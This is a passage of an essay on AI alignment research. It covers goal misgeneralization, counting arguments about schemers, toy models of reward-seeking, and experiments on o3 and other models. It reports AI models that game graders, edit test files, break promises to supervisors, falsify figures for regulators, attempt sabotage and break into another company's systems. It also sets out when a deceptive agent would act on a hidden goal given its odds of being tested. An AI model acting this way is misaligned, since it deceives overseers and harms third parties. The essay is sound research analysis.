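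D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the general problem "underspecification" in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained models repeatedly by the same procedure, changing little more than the random seed. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently when the test conditions changed. This closely resembles the yellow-line experiments, where the seed determined which colour grid an agent relied on.

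*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a more extreme experiment, in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks both for fitting the training data and for doing badly on other data. They obtained classifiers with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training on the same data gave 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples, although many of the bad networks had weights very similar to those of the ordinarily trained networks. The training data allowed both results, and inductive bias determined which one ordinary training reached.

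Perception seems settled in practice partly because this bias often favors the features people would choose, and partly because people can check which features a model uses. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on rulers can photograph lesions without rulers and have a doctor label them. Such checks make it easier to find and break ties between features that fit the training data equally well, but they don't cover conditions nobody thought to vary. If nobody thought to include a certain hospital, its absence is a fixed feature of the training data, just as the absence of a pandemic can be.

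### Whether the world corrects goals

A better version of the claim about perception concerns what happens after training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that an AI system's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its developers intended. In his view, systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks, so different kinds of training lead to similar capabilities. Systems with these capabilities can still have different aims, and he sees no similar pull towards the intended ones.

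Soares's main evidence is the comparison with human evolution that Langosco and colleagues also draw. People can now reason about their genetic fitness, but they invented condoms. Soares points out that clever people often want more accurate beliefs, but don't want to give up enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. The comparison is a single case, and natural selection, unlike human developers, couldn't foresee problems or redesign its training. Soares grants that this gives developers a better chance, but he doubts that current proposals are good enough.

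*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the company Goodfire AI, explains how a model would correct its own skills. Suppose most logarithm problems in its training had answers beginning with 2, and it picked up the habit of starting with 2. When it later designs a bridge, the wrong logarithm makes its simulation of the bridge in a storm come out badly. The model looks for the error, finds the habit and stops relying on it. No trainer has to notice the error, because the model needs a correct logarithm for whatever it is trying to do.

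Suppose a model's training slightly rewarded flattery, and the model came to value making people dependent on it. It might notice this desire, but it would not find out from a failed simulation that the desire is wrong. It would judge the desire by its other desires, and might then drop either the flattery or the niceness. A further desire to want what its trainers want would help, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire reliably.

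Two agents described earlier fit this account. The agent that followed a bad partner between coloured spheres could observe its penalties but kept following, because penalties were relevant only to the goal it had not learned. The agent that cleared its grid of trees eventually learned to spare them, but it did so because it was still training on the correct reward. The correction would have stopped if the designers had switched training off.

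The argument works for agents that act, see results and revise their methods, but it doesn't separate goals from perception in general. A pneumonia classifier that has learned to recognise hospitals outputs a label and gets no feedback about what happens to the patient, so its mistake isn't corrected either. The argument separates a capable agent's beliefs from its goals, and the difference grows as the agent gets better at noticing its own mistakes.

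Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so a system's grasp of what people want should generalize further and more robustly than its ability to act. As evidence, he notes that reward models, which score a system's outputs during training, are often much smaller and easier to train than the system itself.

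This is a good reason to expect that capable systems will know what people want, but like the restaurant-booking assistant, they may know it without pursuing it. If judging outcomes is easy, developers can use a judge to supply correct rewards in many more of the unusual levels than people could label by hand, which would make it easier to break ties between goals during training. The benefit depends largely on whether the judge stays accurate when an agent optimizes against it, and learned rewards often don't.

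*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, partly reconciles the two views by considering how autonomous the AI system is. If people keep supervising a system, their judgements can keep correcting its goals. If it learns and acts by itself for long periods, feedback from the world keeps improving its skills, but nothing comparable corrects its goals. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

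### Simulating the missing features

Designers can vary many fixed features artificially. For example, they can train a scheduler on thousands of written conversations set during pandemics, wars or water shortages, or involving colleagues who can be bribed. For a system that works mainly through text, writing these takes little more effort than describing any other situation. "No feasible variety" is therefore too strong for these features.

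Someone has to think of the feature first, as with the proxies in the maze experiments. Shah and colleagues point out that developers often fail to think of relevant features even for image classifiers, where the situations are simple.

But designers don't need to list every feature. Pandemics, colds, distance and a sleeping baby all give Alice the same reason to prefer a call to a restaurant. An assistant that meets the last three in training loses reward if it always books restaurants, and a fairly natural rule that covers all three is to do what Alice prefers. If it learned that rule, it would book a call in a pandemic too. Networks sometimes learn rules broader than their training. In CoinRun, agents trained with coins in the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

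The model could also learn the narrower rule "book a restaurant unless someone is ill, abroad or has a baby". Which rule it learns depends on inductive bias, and Shah and colleagues expect this bias to make one candidate goal much more likely than the others in practice. Developers may have some influence over this bias. When Li and colleagues gave models different documents before showing them the same examples, the models learned different values from those examples. In OpenAI's experiments, however, the effect of such documents faded in situations that were less like the documents.

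### When the agent can tell that it is a test

Simulation works only if the agent treats the simulated situation as it would the real one. If it can tell the difference, then "this is a simulation" is itself a feature that never varies in training. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, so an agent may be able to tell, although such a remark doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of it.

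How well an agent can recognise a test depends partly on how varied the tests are. A commenter on the post *Broadening the training set for alignment* suspects that developers train on relatively few examples of ethical behaviour in complex situations, and that these examples are so alike that a model would probably recognise them as training or evaluation. The commenter thinks training in more varied contexts should help, but it is hard to say how much. This is a guess about one cause, but it suggests that varied training is useful for making tests harder to recognise, as well as for distinguishing between goals that fit the training data equally well.

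A simple calculation shows what hiding them would achieve. Suppose an agent with a wrong goal thinks that the chance of being in a test is p. If it acts on its goal, it gains G when the situation is real and loses L when it is a test. It holds back as long as

p × L > (1 − p) × G

At p = 0.9, it holds back unless the gain is more than nine times the loss, while at p = 0.1, it acts on its goal unless the loss is more than nine times the gain.

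Designers who want training to correct the agent's goal need it to misbehave during training, so it must mistake tests for reality and think that being tested is unlikely. Designers who only want it to behave well after release benefit if it thinks that being tested is likely, because it will then be careful even when no one is testing it. This second approach leaves the wrong goal in place. It also fails if the agent stands to gain enough from misbehaving, and Carlsmith thinks that a sufficiently ambitious system might accept a small chance of success.

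Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a schemer at all. They point out that neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour completely because of subtle signs that it was no longer in a test. That seems a fair point against models that respond directly to surface cues. It applies less to a system that reasons at length before acting, because a long chain of reasoning can turn a small clue into a large difference in behaviour.

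### The dispute over counting goals

If an intended model and a deceptive one (a "schemer") both fit the training data, we might try to judge which is more likely by counting the possible models of each kind. Carlsmith gives two versions of this argument. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because each gives it a reason to do well in training. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward. In the strict version, it follows that training will probably select a schemer unless some other factor favors a non-schemer.

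Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy version. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it. He compares the strict version to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have gone to a Mexican one because he prefers the food. We can't infer his tastes from the ratio, though it doesn't seem entirely irrelevant.

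Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of ways to answer the remaining ones has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways get most sums wrong. If training picked among them at random, the network would have had almost no chance of learning to add, but networks trained on such examples do generalize to new problems.

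They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which says to give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities this gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) illustrates this with a paradox due to Joseph Bertrand. The question is how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

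| How we choose the chord | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Two random points on the circumference | 1/3 |
| A random point along a radius, with the chord at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| A random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, and which method is right depends on how someone draws the chord. Similarly, the share of schemers may differ greatly depending on whether we count goals, programs or settings of a network's weights. The post still allows that a count should shift our beliefs a little, and by less the further it is from how training works.

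Defenders of counting arguments can accept most of this. Several readers of the essay by Belrose and Pope answered that simple functions should count for more, because more settings of the weights produce them. On that basis, networks should generalize to new sums, since addition is far simpler than a random table of sums. But a schemer can also be simple, because it pursues the same goal during and after training and only its circumstances change. So the fact that networks succeed on new sums refutes the claim that training picks functions at random, but it is weak evidence about schemers.

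The CoinRun results support both sides to some extent. As one reader noted, astronomically many odd rules would have fitted the training set with 2 percent random coins, yet most of the time the agent learned to get the coin. When the coin was always at the end, the agent learned to run right, a simple rule but the wrong one. Inductive bias seems to exclude complicated rivals very effectively, but it doesn't reliably lead to the intended goal rather than one of the few other simple ones that remain.

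The answer therefore depends on how simple scheming is for a network, and the arguments about this are still rough. Schemers might have an advantage because they can have the simplest goals of all, but Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves very few weights. If a model with a trillion weights spends at most 1 percent of them on 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most about a millionth of the model. Any capable model also has to represent what its trainers want, so pointing its motivation at that concept might take almost no extra weights. Belrose and Pope think that scheming requires long chains of reasoning that are hard for networks to implement. A reader replied that this makes little difference if the system can already plan far ahead.

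Belrose and Pope also reject the idea of a determinate inner goal that training must get right. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't make a frog aim at flies rather than at small black dots, however varied its surroundings. They answer that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They regard a goal as a way of describing patterns of behaviour. This removes the problem of choosing between goals that always produce the same behaviour, such as rewards that differ only by shaping. It doesn't solve the scheduler problem, because Alice did face a pandemic, in which the two candidate goals lead to different bookings.

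### Which agents the argument fits

The argument has different force for different systems, depending on what stays fixed in their training and who can change it.

| System | What may stay fixed | Whether added variety can break the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | The hospital, the camera, the background | Yes, once someone collects and labels the missing cases |
| Game agent | Whatever the level generator never changes | Yes, if designers can edit the generator and the reward stays correct |
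| Assistant for real tasks | Pandemics, wars, its own limited abilities | Often, by simulation, if the added cases resemble the ones that matter |
| Agent with a fallible evaluator | The evaluator's accuracy in training | Only if the added cases come with better labels |
| Agent that plans ahead and recognises training | Being in training | Only if it mistakes the added cases for real use |

For the first three, the difference between perceptual features and goals is one of degree. A classifier that looks for rulers and an assistant that always books restaurants are both penalized once training includes enough of the right cases. The assistant's cases are harder to foresee and label, and its mistakes may do more damage, but the remedy is the same. A fallible evaluator is a problem for both classifiers and agents, so it doesn't set goals apart either.

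The last row is a different kind of case. A classifier that detects rulers keeps relying on them whatever data its developers add, and this persistence lets them catch the error. An agent that behaves well because it is in training adapts to every case it recognises as training, so each addition makes it look more like the intended model. Current evidence from mazes and CoinRun doesn't apply to such an agent, because the agents in those experiments don't know they are in training. The argument that variety can't fix an agent's goal requires the agent to know it is in training, to have goals that extend beyond the episode, and to keep those goals as training continues. If any of these conditions fails, the problem is the ordinary one of finding the right levels.

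## Whether more varied training favours reward-seeking

A system with no hidden long-term plan may still behave well in training because it has learned to work out what the grader will score highly, and to do that. The grader is whatever scores the system's work, such as a set of software tests, a model trained on human judgements, or a person. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking, whether the system treats a high score as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal.

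More varied training can't penalize a competent reward-seeker. Like a deceptive model, it would do whatever earns the reward in each new level. Adding tasks where the grader rewards something the developers don't want would strengthen reward-seeking. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, a user asks for an odd number while a note attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones. If this were a training task, an even answer would earn the reward. A reward-seeker loses reward only when it misjudges its grader, and further training tends to correct the misjudgement without changing the motive.

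A stronger worry is that variety makes reward-seeking more likely. "Go right" earns reward in CoinRun but in hardly any other task. A model that trains on a thousand unrelated tasks would need a separate shortcut for nearly every one, whereas "find out what scores highly and do it" earns reward in all of them, and practising it on one task may help with the next. Variety could then remove the narrow proxies but leave reward-seeking in place.

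### When reward-seeking takes over

A 2026 blog post, *Physics of RL*, turns this worry into a small mathematical model. It sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that don't. In one environment, meaning one kind of task with its own grader, the average reward is

R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the chance that an attempt is reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill, a, is the average reward of such attempts. The local skill, b, is the average reward of the other attempts, which use rules of thumb that work in one environment and may not work elsewhere. The skill gap is a − b. We assume p starts very small, because there would be little to explain if reward-seeking were already common.

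Training changes all three quantities. Each has to stay between 0 and 1, so the model writes each one as an S-shaped function of a hidden number that can take any value. Call the hidden numbers z (for p), x (for a) and y (for b). If training moves them in whatever direction raises R, they change at these rates:

z changes at α_z × p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

x changes at α_x × p × a × (1 − a)

y changes at α_y × (1 − p) × b × (1 − b)

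The α's are learnabilities, which set how fast each quantity responds to training. In the first line, reward-seeking becomes more common while it earns more than the alternative and less common while it earns less. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

When p is 0.01, the model makes 99 of every 100 attempts without thinking about the reward, so the local skill gets nearly all the practice. If the local skill catches up with the reward-seeking skill before p has grown much, training stops favouring reward-seeking. In a single environment, reward-seeking can therefore win either if it starts with a higher skill and the local skill improves slowly, or if both skills start at the same level and reward-seeking improves fast enough to pull ahead.

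#### Adding environments

If N environments have the same starting values, and each change in one also produces a fraction c of that change in every other, then each environment gets 1 + (N − 1) × c times as much change as it would alone. The most important case is when the habit of reasoning about reward transfers well and local skills hardly transfer at all. With 100 environments and c = 0.5 for z, z moves about 50 times as fast as it would in a single environment, but y moves no faster.

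A rough calculation shows why a critical number of environments appears. While p is small, the equations imply that 1/p falls at a steady rate for a given skill gap:

1/p falls at α_z × (1 + (N − 1) × c) × (a − b)

Reward-seeking takes over if 1/p gets from its starting value down to near 1 before the local skill closes the gap. Write D for how far 1/p would fall in that time in a single environment. The condition is then roughly

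(1 + (N − 1) × c) × D > 1/p₀

where p₀ is the starting chance. Take D = 5 and c = 0.5 as an example. With one environment and a starting chance of 1 in 100, 1/p falls from 100 to 95, and reward-seeking stays at about 1 percent of attempts. The number of environments needed for it to take over is:

| Starting chance of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 400 |
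| 1 in 10,000 | about 4,000 |

When the starting chance shrinks tenfold, the critical number grows about tenfold. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its simulations, where the two quantities form a roughly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The result depends heavily on local skills transferring less well than reasoning about the grader. If both transferred equally well, local skills would catch up 50 times as fast in the example with 100 environments, D would shrink by the same factor, and the extra environments would make no difference. If reasoning about the grader earned less than simply doing the task, more environments would make that reasoning disappear faster.

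*Physics of RL* also simulated environments that differ from one another. It represented up to 10,000 of them as points in a space, made transfer weaker between distant points, and drew the starting skills and learnabilities at random. The critical number again grew as the starting chance shrank, at a similar rate for three quite different arrangements of points. Only the rate means much, because the post tuned the distances separately for each arrangement. The simulations also assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

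### Assumptions and objections

*Physics of RL* treats the model as a source of hypotheses and describes many of its assumptions as unrealistic. The model assumes that each attempt is either wholly reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all, that transfers from different environments simply add up, and that both kinds of attempt can eventually reach full reward. It also assumes that training covers all the environments at once, whereas real training often moves from easy tasks to hard ones.

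The least realistic assumption is probably that practising without thinking about the reward does nothing to improve attempts that do think about it. A model that has learned to write good code can use that skill in both kinds of attempt. *Physics of RL* points out that allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. If a reward-seeking attempt is an ordinary attempt plus a guess about the grader, the skill gap also lasts as long as the guess raises the reward, and more practice at the task closes it only where doing the task well already earns full reward.

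One reader of the post wanted the model to include a penalty for learning each skill. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skills don't, learning one general skill incurs a smaller penalty than learning hundreds of narrow ones, so training should end up with reward-seeking however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking only works by drawing on the local skills, learning it as well would add to the penalty without any benefit. Another reader thought that motives tied to a particular context might well be easier to learn from, because they keep attention on the most effective strategies.

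The most serious objection to the link with variety, it seems to me, is that reward-seeking isn't the only strategy that works everywhere. A reader mentioned earlier gave arithmetic as an example of a skill that generalizes widely and has nothing to do with reward. The same is true of a motive such as "do what the instructions are meant to achieve", which earns reward in every environment with a good grader. The toy model treats this motive as local, so it transfers little there, but a model could plausibly carry it from one task to the next as easily as the habit of thinking about graders. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues more generally that models are more likely to learn whatever is simple and useful across all their training distributions, and that developers might use this to select for good traits.

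Similarly, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do equally well in training. It says they are far from certain to arise, because inoculation prompting, which changes what the training instructions ask for, can make the intended motivation nearly as successful.

If doing the task and seeking reward are both general motives, they earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader is right in 99 environments out of 100, and in the other it gives full marks for a trick that a model trying to do the task would never use. That one environment gives reward-seeking an average advantage of at most 1 percent. Adding environments with accurate graders reduces the advantage, while adding environments with the same error rate leaves it unchanged, and the reward-seeking habit transfers to the 99 environments where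 it made no difference. On this view, the effect of variety depends mostly on how accurate the new graders are.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning about graders raises reward in practice. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Fable 5, whose unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell. A positive skill gap would produce this result, but suppressing a representation can also do damage unrelated to the model's motives.

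### Measuring what training selects for

The toy model assumes its learnabilities and transfers. Another approach is to measure which traits of a model's responses go with reward and calculate how much more common each trait should become. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework of this kind called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait spread, and they verified it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to settle with measurements what people now mostly argue about in words.

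A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts. The selection part comes from individuals with the trait leaving more or fewer copies, and the transmission part comes from the copies differing from their originals.

Take 100 attempts at a task. Five of them reason about the grader, and 80 percent of those succeed. The other 95 succeed half the time. If the next round copies attempts in proportion to their success, the reward-seeking share becomes 4 out of 51.5, or 7.8 percent. The selection part of the equation gives the same rise of 2.8 percentage points:

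p × (1 − p) × (difference in success) / (average success) = 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3 / 0.515 ≈ 0.028

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests the equation on features inside a network trained on school mathematics problems. One experiment removed the transmission part by holding each response's trait scores fixed for 20 training steps, so that only selection could change the averages. It followed three features: one that initially correlated positively with reward, one that correlated negatively and one that was neutral. The starting correlation predicted the direction of change, but not its size or later course. Because the experiment used a single kind of task, it tests the equation but not the effect of more varied training.

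By this accounting, variety should matter even when the total amount of training stays the same. For example, two traits might be equally common at first. One is a trick that raises success by 30 percentage points in a single environment and does nothing elsewhere. The other is reasoning about the grader, which raises success by 3 points in every environment.

| Environments sharing the same training budget | Average advantage of the trick | Average advantage of reasoning about the grader |
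|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 3 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 3 points |

By this arithmetic, more varied training on the same budget favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The table assumes that a trait is equally common in all environments. But a language model can learn to use the trick only where it works, and then the trick survives alongside the general strategy.

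The toy model makes the same prediction, but the effect has a limit. If 100 environments share a fixed budget, each gets a hundredth of the training, so local skills improve at a hundredth of their former speed. With c = 0.5, the habit of reasoning about reward still spreads at about half its former speed, because training in every environment contributes to it. But once there are so many environments that local skills barely improve during the run, adding more has no further effect. A model that starts with a small enough chance of reward-seeking would then never become reward-seeking, however varied its training.

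### What o3 did when its beliefs about the grader changed

The largest experiment on reward-seeking comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to see when the grader rewards what the developers want, so they changed the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts, describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader favours one style of code and its users favour another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents that described the reverse. If each copy writes in the style that its documents say the grader favours, the model is following the grader.

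They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model might have recognized a test or not believed it. They also tried documents about one authority at a time, but this failed. A model that learned that European law favoured a certain coding style concluded that OpenAI's leadership must favour it too, and adopted it for that reason. Giving two authorities opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

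To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the documents revealed whom each copy was trained to please. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other kinds of coding task, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that model's weak training, and note that the lean shrank during development as they used more varied data and trained for longer.

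They then applied the method to four stages of a single capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each stage they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. The lean towards the grader grew from the early to the late stages, whichever authority the grader was set against. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later models hadn't just become better at absorbing documents in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

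Coding style is harmless, so a second version of the experiment tested honesty. The agent can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using that tool. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
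|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late model broke its promise far more often than the early one when it believed the grader would reward breaking it, and kept it more often when it believed the grader would reward honesty. An evaluation in which the model expects honesty to score well would therefore rate the late model as more trustworthy. In a second task, where the model chose between reporting true figures to a regulator and falsifying them, its behaviour also depended on its beliefs about the grader.

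The same method had a larger effect in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that the model could pass by editing the test files. On one coding style, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

#### Why this doesn't show that variety is the cause

The late version of o3 had received more reinforcement learning than the early one. A model also becomes more capable during a run and may come to understand its own situation better, and either change could increase reward-seeking even if more varied training did not. Højmark and colleagues checked several explanations, such as longer reasoning giving the model more chances to remember the documents, and found that none accounted for the rise. But the experiment did not compare narrow and broad training,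 and it covers only one run of one family of models.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This could mean that the rise in o3 was particular to o3, or that Olmo's reinforcement learning was too short or too narrow to produce it. It could also be a failure of the method. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that when the method finds nothing in a new model, it is unclear whether there is nothing to find. vigji's attempt was a project on a training course, which makes that kind of failure harder to exclude. Like the o3 study, it compares less training with more.

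*Physics of RL* sketches an experiment to isolate the effect of variety. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about the grader gives a measurable advantage, and first train a model to do a little of it, so that the behaviour appears without an enormous run. They would then run reinforcement learning on single environments and on sets of different sizes. If the toy model is right, larger sets should need less of this initial training before reward-seeking takes over. The total number of reinforcement learning steps would have to be the same for every set, to separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of training. The experiment would also measure how far reward-seeking and ordinary skills transfer to environments left out of training, because the toy model's prediction depends most on its assumption about this transfer.

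A model's starting tendencies may matter as much as the variety of its training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how these tendencies shape the result of reinforcement learning, and one of its themes is that those already common tend to get more practice and grow further. In the example above, reward-seeking needed 400 environments instead of 40 when it was ten times rarer at the start. Developers who need broad training for other reasons could instead try to lower the starting chance of reward-seeking through the text and examples the model sees earlier.

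### Variety in safety training

The evidence that variety helps comes from safety training, where the varied examples are about how to behave. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a language model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding environments from the company's pipeline. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways the training had never rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training based on ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training reduced the misbehaviour in agent work too.

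This resembles the mouse that found its cheese only after training included mazes with cheese away from the corner. The first round of safety training rewarded behaving well everywhere and behaving well only in conversations equally, and wider training favoured the former. It worked because the rewards in the added situations penalised misbehaviour.

The result is harder to interpret if the model is a reward-seeker. It might now care more about behaving well, or it might have learned that graders check for good behaviour in agentic tasks as well as in chat. Both would produce the same test scores. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility for safety training in general, and cite earlier work in which such training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Researchers could use their method to instil opposite beliefs about the grader before and after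 the varied safety training, and test whether the model's honesty still depends on those beliefs.

Training on good behaviour in realistic situations has also improved behaviour in situations outside the training set. OpenAI researchers reported this in 2026 for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main result with open models and data. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 16 attempts at 32 prompts, GPT-OSS-20B did better in subject areas left out of training and on separate alignment tests, and it better resisted prompts urging it to adopt a harmful persona. The gains on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

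These results fit the selection arithmetic as well as the reward-seeking results do. Truthfulness that earns reward in health, science and education also works across environments, so varied training should favour it over a habit that earns reward in only one. In the toy model, as Puria (2026) describes it in *Puria's Shortform*, a well-rewarded behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of the AI's other motivations in that context. But truthful answers in training can come from either truthfulness or reward-seeking, and the reward strengthens whichever one produced them.

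### Misgeneralization or a flawed reward

Whether reward-seeking is a case of goal misgeneralization depends on what the training reward was. Reward-seeking is distinct from reward hacking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that earn high reward. He gives an example of each combination of the two. A video-game boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any idea of what a reward is. A coding model that sees how to fake a test result, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. A third model fakes the result because it expects this to earn a high reward, so it does both. A fourth does neither, because it solves the task without thinking about its score.

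Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a wrongly specified reward by asking how the bad behaviour would score on the training reward. For reward-seekers, the answer varies from case to case.

| What the model does | Would it have scored well in training? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the software tests, and the training grader accepts the result | Yes | Wrongly specified reward |
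| Breaks a promise to pass the tests, when the grader checks only the tests | Yes | Wrongly specified reward |
| Behaves well wherever graders check, and cuts corners where it thinks nobody will | No | Goal misgeneralization |
| Breaks into another company's systems while pursuing a high score | No | Goal misgeneralization, perhaps with flawed rewards behind it |

The last row is based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded such a break-in, and that the agents did it because they were pursuing high reward in a new situation. The training reward may still have contributed, because Redwood Research's cheating models show that rewarding one kind of cheating can make a model focus more on graders in general. A flawed reward in some environments can therefore lead to misgeneralization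 in others, and outsiders who can't see the training rewards often can't tell how much the flawed reward and the misgeneralization each contributed.

The promise-breaking result is ambiguous for the same reason. If o3's capabilities training rewarded passing tests without checking how the model passed them, a broken promise that led to a pass would have scored well. The late model's 87 percent rate of promise-breaking would then reflect what its training had rewarded. The drop to 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty shows that it was following the grader and not just a habit of finishing tasks.

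A wrongly specified reward needs better graders, and the theorems on fallible evaluators suggest that adding tasks without better labels won't help. Misgeneralization with accurate graders is harder to fix, because a reward-seeker gets full reward on every task the developers add. Developers might vary the grading instead. In another of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model from the o3 training run found a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. If some of these scripts were decoys and the real grader checked something else, fitting the code to the script would often lose reward, and reasoning about the grader would earn less than doing the task. In the toy model, this would make the skill gap negative, so adding environments would work against reward-seeking. But the model might just learn to recognize decoys.
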